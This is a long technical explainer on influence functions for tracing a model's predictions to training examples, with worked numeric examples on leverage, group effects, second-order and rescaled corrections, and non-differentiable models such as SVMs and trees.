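# The limits of influence functions for tracing predictions to training examples

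## What does it mean for a training example to influence a prediction?

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how much one observation affects a fitted model. In machine learning, they are a leading tool for training data attribution, which assigns each training example a share of responsibility for something a trained model does. Suppose an image classifier labels a photo as a fish. An influence function gives every training picture a score that estimates how the classifier's answer would change if that picture had been left out of training. The method is attractive mainly because it requires no new training run, and a single run of a large model can cost millions of dollars.

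Influence functions began as a way to study robustness. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, analysed statistical estimates through their derivatives, which measure roughly how fast an estimate changes when one observation gets a little extra weight. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gave analysts a measure of how much a regression changes when they delete one data point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to image classifiers and other modern machine learning models.

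People mostly want influence scores to explain predictions and to find faults in training data. Koh and Liang did both in an experiment with a simple classifier that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training it, they deleted 20 of the 24 young children from the data, so that three of the remaining four were readmitted cases. The classifier then made wrong predictions for many children it had not been trained on. Its learned weights did not make the cause obvious, because 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the feature marking a child. The influence scores for one of the errors did reveal the cause, since the four children's scores were 30 to 40 times as large, in absolute value, as the next example's. More recently, people have hoped to use influence scores to assign credit for training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and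 colleagues, 2026) lists compensation for rights holders among the applications.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A straight line has two, and a large language model has billions. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and the goal of training is to make the average loss over the training set small.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that every newborn baby weighs θ kg. We train it on five babies weighing 2.8, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 5.0 kg. The loss on a baby of weight y is the squared error, (y − θ)². The average loss is a U-shaped function of θ, and training finds its lowest point, which is at 3.6, the mean of the five weights.

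The gradient is the slope of the curve, here 2(θ − 3.6). At θ = 4 the slope is 0.8, so a smaller θ would reduce the loss; at 3.6 the slope is zero and training stops. Each baby also has its own gradient. At θ = 3.6 the slope for the 5 kg baby is −2.8, so a higher θ would reduce that baby's loss, but the slopes for the other four add up to +2.8, which makes the total zero. If any baby with a nonzero slope were removed, the remaining slopes would no longer add up to zero. In a model with many parameters, the gradient is a list of rates of change, one for each parameter.

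How far the lowest point then moves depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. The same imbalance moves the lowest point only slightly in a steep, narrow valley and a long way in a shallow one. The newborn model's curvature is 2 everywhere. In a model with many parameters, curvature differs by direction, so describing it takes a matrix called the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. An influence function uses gradients and the Hessian to predict where the lowest point would move if one example were removed.

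### Removing an example and training again

The thing it tries to predict has a direct definition. Call the input whose prediction needs explaining, together with its output, the query. Leave-one-out retraining means removing one training example z, training again on the rest, and comparing the query's loss before and after:

$$\text{effect of } z = L(\text{query};\ \theta_{\text{without } z}) - L(\text{query};\ \theta_{\text{with } z})$$

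If the loss rises when the example is removed, the example was helping. An influence score estimates this change in loss, so a positive score marks a helpful example and a negative score a harmful one. (Some formulas use the opposite sign.) *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls the helpful examples proponents and the harmful ones opponents.

The whole calculation for the newborn model fits in a table. The query is a sixth baby, who weighs 3.2 kg. The model predicts 3.6 kg, so the loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

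| Baby removed | New prediction | Query's loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 kg | 3.80 | 0.36 | +0.20 |
| 3.2 kg | 3.70 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| 3.4 kg | 3.65 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 3.6 kg | 3.60 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 5.0 kg | 3.25 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

Measuring each of the five babies' influence takes five retrainings, each with one baby left out. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* does the same for a model that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements, which takes 222 retrainings for 222 penguins. Removing the most influential penguin changed the predicted probabilities by 1.2 percentage points on average. Models this small train in moments, but with 1,000 examples and a model that takes a day to train, the chapter estimates that the retrainings would take almost three years.

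Retraining a model without each example in turn is impractical for web-scale training sets. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, gathered 2.7 billion pages in its April 2024 crawl alone, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a training set drawn from 96 such crawls. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, lists about 47 days of pretraining on up to 1,024 high-end processors, within a 56-day project that would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. At 47 days a run, removing each page of that single crawl in turn would take the same cluster about 350 million years. Filtering would reduce the number of pages, but hardly by enough to make this practical.

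Cook showed that in linear regression, a little algebra gives the exact effect of deleting each point in turn, using only the one fit to the full data. With n points, this avoids running n more regressions. Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, which is why researchers are interested in estimates.

The definition also leaves open which effect to measure. In the table, the 5 kg baby changes the *prediction* most, from 3.6 to 3.25, but the 2.8 kg baby changes the query's *loss* most. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence has no meaning until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the data, and the training process that follows. They tested this on a clothing-image classifier simple enough for exact calculation. Ranking the training images by their effect on the query's loss gave a significantly different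 order from ranking them by their effect on the classifier's raw score for a class. Both rankings were exact, so estimation error could not explain the difference. Some attribution methods therefore disagree because they are estimating different quantities. The query's loss is the usual choice, mostly because it is convenient.

Influence is also hard to measure because training is random. Neural networks start from random parameters and usually process the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data generally produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that retraining once without an example therefore mixes the effect of removing it with random variation. Averaging over many runs separates the two, but it multiplies an already infeasible amount of computation, and the average can still hide some effects.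 In a small regression problem from the paper, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted the average modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Which example is "more influential" depends on whether one cares about the typical model or about how much models vary.

### Influential examples, outliers, lookalikes and prototypes

The newborn table also shows the difference between four things that people often confuse. The most influential example for this query is the 2.8 kg baby. The outlier, an example far from the rest of the data, is the 5 kg baby. The example most similar to the query is the 3.2 kg baby, which matches it exactly but has less than half the influence of the 2.8 kg baby. A prototype is a training example that someone shows to a person as a representative case, to explain a prediction or a class. A sensible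 choice here would be the 3.6 kg baby, which is right at the average, although removing it changes nothing.

Real data show the same gaps. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a statistics lesson, fits a line with a slope of 5.12 to 20 points, then adds one more point in various places. A point far above or below the line but near the middle of the horizontal range is an outlier, but it only changes the slope to 5.04. A point far out to the side but close to the line has high leverage, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly an example's features let it pull the fit towards itself. It also changes the slope little, to 4.93. Only a point that is both far out to the side and far from the line is influential, and it lowers the slope to 3.32.

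The worst-fitting example may therefore not be the most influential one. Cook found this in data relating employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The largest residual (the gap between the observed and fitted values, divided by its standard error) was for 1956, but deleting 1951 changed the fit most. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. By 1986, statisticians had proposed many measures of outliers and influence. In *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, Chatterjee and Hadi (1986) called the number "bewilderingly large" and argued that three of the measures, with some graphs, were enough.

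Influence differs from similarity, but the two are easy to confuse when the data are images or text, because a similar example seems like a natural explanation for a prediction. Koh and Liang estimated influence for two classifiers trained on the same 1,800 photos of dogs and fish. For a support vector machine, a classifier that here used raw pixels, influence faded with distance from the query image, and nearby fish were mostly helpful. A search for similar pictures would therefore have found much the same examples. For a neural network, pixel distance was a poor guide to influence, and some of the photos that most helped it recognise a fish were of dogs that looked nothing like the query. Training examples with the same label as the query can also hurt a prediction. In a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, Koh and Liang found training sevens that made the model less confident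 about a query that was also a seven.

Prototypes also tend to score low because the training set contains many examples like them. A large collection of handwritten digits contains thousands of clearly written sevens. Any one of them could illustrate what the model has learned about sevens, but its leave-one-out effect can be close to zero because the others remain. Removing all of them would make the model worse at recognizing sevens. As Hammoudeh and Lowd note, related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, and removing one example at a time misses it.

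### Grading an estimate against retraining

Retraining a model once for each training example left out is usually impractical, but researchers can do it for some examples in a small model to check influence estimates. They compute influence scores for a few dozen or a few hundred training examples, retrain without each one, and measure how well the scores match the actual changes in the prediction.

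Pearson correlation compares sizes. For estimated effects a and measured effects b, with means ā and b̄, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the pairs of numbers lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and about 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank in its column, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

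Pearson and Spearman correlation can give very different scores. Suppose the measured effects of five examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and the estimates are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100. Pearson correlation is 0.999, because the one huge effect dominates the calculation. Spearman correlation is exactly 0, because the estimates put the other four in reverse order. If the measured effects are instead 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the estimates are 1, 2, 3 and 40, Spearman correlation is 1 and Pearson correlation is 0.80. Neither correlation detects an error of scale, so estimates that are all ten times too large score 1 on both. This is harmless for someone who only wants to find the top few examples to look at, but serious for someone who wants to know how much the loss would change.

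In the best-known early result for a neural network, Koh and Liang reported a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and measured effects of removing individual training examples. They used an image network with 2,616 parameters and, after each removal, continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh. They tested only the 100 examples with the largest estimated effects, so the correlation could not reflect any examples with small estimated effects but large true ones.

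## How is influence estimated without retraining, and when is the estimate accurate?

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example by considering a tiny change in its weight. They calculate the rate at which the fitted parameters respond to that change, then extrapolate linearly to full removal. In simple models, most of the estimate's error comes from a single term that the derivation drops.

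### Deriving the formula

The steps below follow the standard derivation, as Koh and Liang give it. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on one example z, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Training has found the parameters θ̂ that make R as small as possible. Now give the example z a little extra weight ε. The new best parameters, θ_ε, minimise

$$R(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

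Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z altogether.

At the new minimum the gradient, written ∇, must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

This equation involves gradients at θ_ε, which nobody knows without retraining. The next step is to express them through quantities at θ̂, which are known. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, θ_ε − θ̂. Over a short distance, a gradient changes by roughly the curvature times the distance, so

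$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \varepsilon\, \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\,\Delta \approx 0$$

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss, and ∇²L is the Hessian of the loss on z alone. The loss must be twice differentiable for these Hessians to exist. The change must also be small, because the expansion treats the curvature as constant over it.

Two of the four terms then disappear. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero if training really reached a minimum, which is a third assumption. The last term multiplies two small numbers, ε and Δ, so the derivation drops it as negligible. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), and solving for Δ gives

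$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. If it is flat in some direction, H has no inverse, and if it curves downwards, θ̂ is not a minimum. (Neural networks usually break this assumption and the previous one.)

Finally, set ε to −1/n and apply the chain rule. The query's loss changes by approximately its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

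$$\text{influence score of } z = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(\text{query}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The product of the query's gradient and the inverse Hessian is the same for every training example, so it needs to be computed only once. Scoring each example then takes one gradient and one dot product.

The inverse Hessian takes the most computation, but leaving it out changes the estimates. When Koh and Liang left it out for their classifier of handwritten ones and sevens, every training seven seemed to help the model recognise a seven and every training one seemed to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. The harmful sevens showed up only when the inverse Hessian was included. It accounts for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. An example gets more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction in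 which the other examples hardly vary, because moving that way barely raises their loss.

### Checking the formula on the newborn model

The newborn model is small enough to check by hand. Its Hessian is 2, the gradient for a baby of weight y is 2(3.6 − y), and the gradient for the 3.2 kg query is 0.8. With five babies, the influence score is 0.16 × (3.6 − y).

| Baby removed | Influence score | Actual change in loss |
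|---|---|---|
| 2.8 kg | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| 3.2 kg | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 3.4 kg | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| 3.6 kg | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5.0 kg | −0.22 | −0.16 |

The scores have the correct signs and the correct order from most helpful to most harmful, but their sizes are wrong. The scores for the helpful babies are too small, and the score for the 5 kg baby is too large. That score implies that the query's loss would fall by 0.22, which is impossible because the loss was only 0.16 and a squared error cannot be negative. Judging by the size of the scores, the 5 kg baby is the most influential in either direction, but the 2.8 kg baby actually has the most influence.

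The estimate has two separate errors. The chain rule approximates the query's loss as a straight line, although the loss is a curve. The formula also underestimates the parameter change. Removing the 5 kg baby lowers the prediction by 0.35 kg, but the formula gives 0.28 kg, and it underestimates the effect by the same 20% for every other baby whose removal changes the prediction.

### Why high-leverage points come out too small

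The 20% shortfall comes entirely from the dropped term. Keeping it gives

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(H - \frac{1}{n}\nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\right)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

which is called a Newton step. The only difference is that it uses the curvature of the data that *remain*. An influence function uses the curvature of the full data, including the example that is supposed to be gone. This makes the valley seem steeper than it will be after the removal, so the estimated change is too small. For linear regression with squared error, the curvature does not depend on the parameters, and the Newton step is exact.

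How much curvature disappears with a point depends on its leverage. For a line through the origin, the leverage h of a point is its own x² divided by the sum of x² over all points. In linear regression, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out, the relation is simple:

$$\text{true change} = \frac{\text{estimated change}}{1 - h}$$

Each of the five babies has a leverage of 1/5, so every estimate of the parameter change is 80% of the true change. This error matters little when the factor is constant, but it matters more when leverage varies between points.

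In a regression through the origin with four points, where x = 1, 1, 1, 3 and y = 1, 1, 1, 0, the fitted slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 3/12 = 0.25. The first three points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, so removing the last point raises the slope by 0.75.

The line predicts 0.75 at x = 3, where the true value is 0, so the last point's gradient is 2 × 3 × 0.75 = 4.5. The Hessian is the average of 2x², which is 6. The influence function's estimate of the change is therefore (1/4) × 4.5/6 = 0.1875, only a quarter of the true change. This ratio equals one minus the last point's leverage, which is 9/12 = 0.75.

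The estimate is much better for the other three points. Each has a leverage of 1/12, and removing one lowers the slope by 0.068, against an estimate of 0.063. The influence function therefore gives the last point three times the influence of any of the others, when its actual influence is eleven times theirs. The model is linear, its loss is quadratic and training finds the exact minimum, so the only assumption it breaks is that removing one point is a small change.

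The higher a point's leverage, the more it can move the fit and the more its influence score underestimates its effect, so the estimate tends to be worst for the points that matter most. Hu and colleagues show a regression in which removing the point with the highest leverage changes the prediction more than removing the point with the highest influence score. They conclude that a high overall correlation between scores and true effects does not guarantee accurate scores for the extreme examples.

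High leverage is rare when data are plentiful. In linear regression, the points' leverages add up to the number of parameters (in the example above, 0.75 plus three times 1/12 makes 1), so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 100 parameters and 100,000 examples, the average is 0.001, and the estimate for an average point is nearly perfect. If there are only 200 examples, the average rises to 0.5, and a typical estimate is half of what it should be.

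This helps explain why influence functions were so accurate in Koh and Liang's main test on a simple model. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into class probabilities, to recognise the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. The model had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, about seven images per parameter. Training also penalised large parameters (regularisation), which adds curvature and lowers leverage further. Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely, but, as in their neural network test, they left out the images with small estimated effects.

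### Removing a group of examples

Questions about influence often concern many examples at once, such as everything from one hospital or one paid annotator. The usual estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores. This follows from the formula, because it is linear in the training gradient and a group's gradient is the sum of its members' gradients.

Adding scores ignores interactions between examples. Suppose the last point in the regression above appears twice, so that x = 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and y = 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The slope is now 3/21 = 0.143. Removing one copy raises it to only 0.25, a change of 0.107, because the other copy still keeps the slope low. Adding the two separate effects gives 0.214, but removing both copies raises the slope to 1, a change of 0.857, which is four times the sum. The influence function estimates a change of only 0.122 because it also underestimates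 each copy's separate effect.

Hu and colleagues give the general rule for linear regression. If a point with leverage h appears c times, removing all the copies has

$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

times the effect of removing one. The ratio is always greater than c, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1. They call this amplification, and expect it for clusters of similar points as well as for exact copies. Interactions can also go the other way. Two points may each raise a prediction when removed alone, yet removing both may raise it by less than removing just one of them. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. Both effects depend on cross-leverage, a measure of how strongly one point's features pull on the fit at another point. If all the cross-leverages are zero, the separate effects add up exactly.

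*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) proves an exact formula for the effect of removing any set of points from a least-squares fit. The formula combines the removed points' gradients with the inverse curvature of the loss on the remaining points, so it is a Newton step for the whole group.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether influence functions fail for large groups, as all this suggests they should, and were surprised by the result. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups whose members had something in common, such as similar features or large influence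 on the same query. They then retrained the model without each group.

The estimated effects were often far from the actual ones, usually too small, but they ranked the groups very well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Effects were not underestimated for groups whose removal lowered the query's loss, as with the 5 kg baby. Koh and colleagues also studied two datasets in which groups arise naturally. In one, crowdworkers had written sentence pairs for a language task, and the correlation between each worker's estimated and actual effect was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence.

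Koh and colleagues also showed that influence functions are not guaranteed to rank groups well. They built artificial datasets in which the influence function and the Newton step gave estimates with opposite signs for the same group, and others in which the two had little correlation even though each group consisted of copies of a single point. On most of their real datasets, the Newton step was very close to the results of retraining, so most of the influence function's error there came from using the wrong curvature. They did not explain why the rankings were so good on real data.

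### Keeping more of the curvature

The Newton step is accurate, but it takes too much computation to use in every case. An influence function inverts one Hessian and reuses the inverse for every example and every group, while a Newton step needs a new inverse for each group. The Newton step also loses additivity, so its estimate for a group is not the sum of its estimates for the individual examples. Several methods are therefore designed to recover some of its accuracy with less computation.

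One approach is to carry the expansion in ε a step further. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, keep the terms in ε² as well as those in ε, assuming that the third derivatives of the loss are small. Let p be the fraction of the data in the group, H_U the average Hessian of the group's members, and s the change in the parameters that an ordinary influence function predicts. For removal, their estimate is

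$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{1-p}\left[\,s + \frac{p}{1-p}\left(H^{-1}H_U - I\right)s\,\right]$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. The part in round brackets compares the group's curvature with that of the whole training set. If the two are equal, it vanishes, and the only correction left is the factor 1/(1 − p), which allows for the smaller dataset. If the group has more than its share of the curvature, the estimate grows.

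In the four-point regression, this raises the estimate for the last point from 0.19 to 0.42, still well short of the true change of 0.75. The gap remains because the exact correction, 1/(1 − h), equals the infinite sum 1 + h + h² + h³ + …, and an ordinary influence function keeps only the 1. When h is 0.75, the later terms shrink slowly, and it takes eight of them to reach 90% of the true change. Adding one more term to the expansion helps most when leverage is moderate.

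Basu and colleagues tested their estimate with logistic regression on MNIST, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the training images. When they removed a random half of the data, their estimate's Pearson correlation with the retrained results was over 55% higher than the first-order estimate's. The gain was slight for small random groups, as expected, because removing them hardly changes the model. For groups of images from the same class, the gain was at least 15% at every group size. In a small neural network, neither estimate correlated significantly with the retrained results.

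A simpler fix is to correct each example for its own leverage and then add the results. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take a separate Newton step for each example and sum the steps over the group. In linear and logistic regression this amounts to dividing each example's estimated parameter change by 1 − h, so it needs no new Hessian inverse. For logistic regression the leverage is

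$$h_i = \hat y_i\,(1 - \hat y_i)\; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

where ŷ is the model's predicted probability for the example, x is its list of features, and H is here the sum of the examples' Hessians instead of the average. The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is confident, so examples that the model is sure about have little leverage.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five two-class problems with images, emails and sound recordings. Several had few examples relative to their number of features. The dog and fish photos, for instance, had 1,800 examples and 2,048 features. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data, choosing examples at random, for similarity, or for high influence. In scatter plots of estimated against actual effects, the rescaled estimates mostly lay along the diagonal, close to the Newton steps, while the ordinary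 estimates were usually too small. The main exception was the sound recordings, where even the rescaled estimates were visibly off.

The gap depended on the amount of data. With 40,000 film reviews and 512 features, ordinary and rescaled estimates were similar. As Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the number of reviews, the ordinary estimates got worse while the rescaled ones mostly stayed accurate. On the dog and fish photos, ordinary influence functions became accurate only under strong regularisation, as leverage predicts.

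Rescaling also explains much of the puzzle that Koh and colleagues left open. When most examples have similar leverage, ordinary influence functions underestimate effects by roughly the same factor, so the ranking is preserved, but the ranking can be wrong when leverage differs a lot between groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins found this in a classifier of cat and dog pictures, where groups chosen by different methods had very different ratios of estimated to actual effect. The ordinary scores ranked these groups in the wrong order, while the rescaled scores ranked them correctly.

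The correction also matters for security, because people use influence scores to look for examples that an attacker has planted in the training data. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a classifier of trucks and cars, added a test image to its training data with the wrong label, and estimated how removing that image would change the model's output for it. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect, so an attacker could plant examples that do more damage than their scores indicate. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the actual effect.

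Rescaling does not account for interactions between examples. In the regression with the duplicated point, it gives each copy's separate effect exactly but estimates the pair's combined effect as 0.214 instead of 0.857. Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that interactions matter less with many features, because two random examples then point in nearly perpendicular directions. For linear regression on random data with n examples and d features, they show that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than n/√d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that limit is 1,000 examples when n is 10,000 and d is 100. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions required groups no larger than about n/d², which is a single example in this case.

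Those guarantees are upper limits, so the actual errors could be much smaller. A follow-up paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), derives how the actual errors scale for logistic regression on random data, where the number of examples n is much larger than the number of features d. When one example is removed at random, the typical error in the parameters is proportional to d/n² for a Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for an influence function, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the influence function's error is therefore about ten times as large. Doubling the number of examples cuts both errors to roughly a quarter.

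The follow-up by Rubinstein and Hopkins also relaxes the curvature assumption, requiring the loss to curve upwards by at least some fixed amount only near the parameters that the Newton step produces. Earlier proofs assumed this everywhere, which is false for plain logistic regression, where the curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow.

They also found that large random groups need a second correction. Removing half the data at random removes about half of the total curvature, so the parameters move about twice as far as an estimate based on the full curvature predicts, even if no single example has much leverage. Multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k), where k is the number of examples removed, corrects this. In tests on 65,536 artificial examples and on the film reviews, this doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were far more accurate than the other two methods,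 especially for large removals. For the worst possible choice of group, they prove that a single rescaling is almost as accurate as a Newton step, but the proof covers only random data, which contain none of the near-duplicates that make amplification severe.

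## What happens when the model has no usable derivatives?

Deriving an influence function requires a loss that can be differentiated twice. The derivatives are missing or useless in three common situations: the loss has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly; the model consists of discrete choices, as a decision tree does; or the outcome of interest jumps, as accuracy and yes-or-no decisions do. Kinks are fairly easy to repair in simple models. Discrete choices are harder, because a derivative can exist and be correct but still give no information about the effect of removing an example.

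### Smoothing a kink

A support vector machine (SVM) uses a weighted sum of features to sort examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Let s be an example's label times its weighted sum, so that s is large when the classifier is right by a wide margin. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), which falls in a straight line until s reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at s = 1, where it does not exist.

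The only curvature left in the Hessian comes from the penalty on large weights, and this makes the estimates too large. Suppose an SVM has a single weight w and two training examples, both labelled +1, with feature values of 1 and 0.5. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty of 0.1w², and the best weight is 1.25. If the example at 0.5 is removed, the penalty reduces w only to 1, because below that the remaining example's loss rises faster than the penalty falls. The true change is −0.25, but the influence function predicts −1.25, which is five times as large, because the derivatives at w = 1.25 do not reflect the kink in the remaining example's loss at w = 1.

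Koh and Liang found the same problem in an SVM that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. They took a misclassified test image and the 100 training images with the most estimated influence on it, and retrained without each one. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects. They then kept the trained weights but calculated influence with a smoothed version of the loss:

$$\text{SmoothHinge}(s, t) = t \log\left(1 + \exp\left(\frac{1 - s}{t}\right)\right)$$

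The smoothed hinge gets closer to the real hinge as t shrinks. Its second derivative is a bump centred on the kink, with a height of 1/(4t) and a width proportional to t, so examples near the kink now add curvature. With t at 0.001, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining the original SVM. With t at 0.1, the correlation was 0.91.

The best t depends on how close the examples are to the kink. In the two-example SVM, setting t to 0.1 shrinks the estimate from −1.25 to −0.42, but setting it to 0.001 leaves the estimate unchanged, because the nearest example is 0.25 from the kink and the bump is too narrow to reach it. A tiny t probably worked for the digits because a trained SVM usually has some examples right at the kink.

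Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions*, avoid choosing t by smoothing the loss, taking a Newton step, and then letting the smoothing shrink to zero in the resulting formula. They wanted to estimate a model's average error on left-out examples, which helps in choosing the strength of the penalty. Their approach also covers the lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty has a kink at zero and sets many weights to exactly zero. For the lasso, an example's error when left out is approximately its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is its leverage calculated from only the features that the lasso keeps. This is the leverage correction from ordinary regression, and it can fail when removing an example changes which features the lasso keeps.

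Estimates are also unnecessary for SVMs. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) notes that several exact methods for deleting examples from an SVM already existed, originally to speed up leave-one-out testing.

### Kinks inside neural networks

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) and so have the same kind of kink as the hinge loss. Koh and Liang suggested training such models as usual and swapping in smoothed parts only to calculate influence. Their SVM experiment is weak evidence that this works, because an SVM has a single kinked function, applied at the end, and its training has only one minimum. The neural network they retrained to check their estimates used tanh, which is smooth.

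A ReLU network's Hessian, unlike an SVM's, is not nearly empty, because the usual classification loss is curved and the multiplication of weights in successive layers adds more curvature. The ReLUs themselves add no curvature away from their kinks. At a kink, software conventionally sets the second derivative to zero, which *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) describes as a computational rule and not a true derivative. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a simple one-hidden-layer network can be differentiated twice at its nonzero training inputs as long as none of them puts a unit exactly on its kink, a condition that can be checked after training.

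The derivatives therefore usually exist, but they can miss what happens over a larger step. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) points out that units that switch on or off during a step add curvature that the ordinary Hessian leaves out. Smoothing the units brings back the problem of choosing t. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) finds that as the smoothed function gets closer to a real ReLU, fewer units contribute second derivatives, but those derivatives are very large. An influence estimate could then depend heavily on which few units are near their kinks.

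Influence estimates can still be accurate when a model has kinks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports high-quality estimates for certain ReLU networks, but does not establish how the number of linear pieces in a network affects the estimates.

### Holding a tree's structure fixed

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether x is below 2.5, until the input reaches an endpoint called a leaf. A regression tree then predicts the average target value of the training examples in that leaf. The average has derivatives, but the choice of tests is discrete and so has no usable derivative.

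Consider a tree with a single split, trained on four points:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Training compares the three possible splits and picks the one with the smallest total squared error. Splitting between 2 and 3 gives an error of 16, and the other two splits give 18.7 each. The tree therefore predicts 2 on the left and 8 on the right, so its prediction at x = 2 is 2. Without the last point, the best split is between 1 and 2, and the prediction at x = 2 becomes 5, the average of 4 and 6. An estimate that holds the split fixed gives no change, because the last point was in the other leaf.

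The derivative here is correctly zero, but it does not predict the effect of removing the last point. As that point's weight falls from 1 to 0, the prediction at x = 2 stays at exactly 2 until the weight reaches about 0.65. The split then moves, and the prediction jumps to 6.2 before gradually falling to 5. Every higher derivative at the starting weight is also zero, so adding more terms to the expansion would not help.

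Most research on influence in trees concerns gradient-boosted decision trees, which are widely used for tabular data. They add together many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, proposed two ways to estimate influence in these models:

- **LeafRefit** removes an example, keeps every split, and recalculates the leaf values one tree at a time. A change in an early tree alters the errors that later trees fit, so the effects can spread through the whole model.
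- **LeafInfluence** calculates the derivative of each leaf value with respect to the example's weight. A small enough change in weight normally leaves the splits alone, so holding them fixed gives the correct derivative.

Sharchilev and colleagues tested both methods on a dataset for predicting people's incomes. They took 2,000 training examples whose removal left every split in place and 2,000 whose removal changed the structure. They then scored how well each method ranked the 100 most influential examples, with 1 as a perfect score. Compared with retraining, LeafRefit scored 1.00 when the structure stayed the same and 0.10 when it changed. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 in both groups, but it was compared with the true derivative, so this result doesn't measure how well it predicts the effect of removing an example.

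The scores were still useful for finding faults in data. When Sharchilev and colleagues flipped thousands of training labels in three datasets, both methods found the flipped labels nearly as well as the best detector they tried. They also repeated the hospital readmission experiment with a different gap in the data, removing 152 of the 169 readmitted patients in their forties from a training set of 20,000. For test patients in that age group, the 17 readmitted patients who remained had the largest average influence under both methods.

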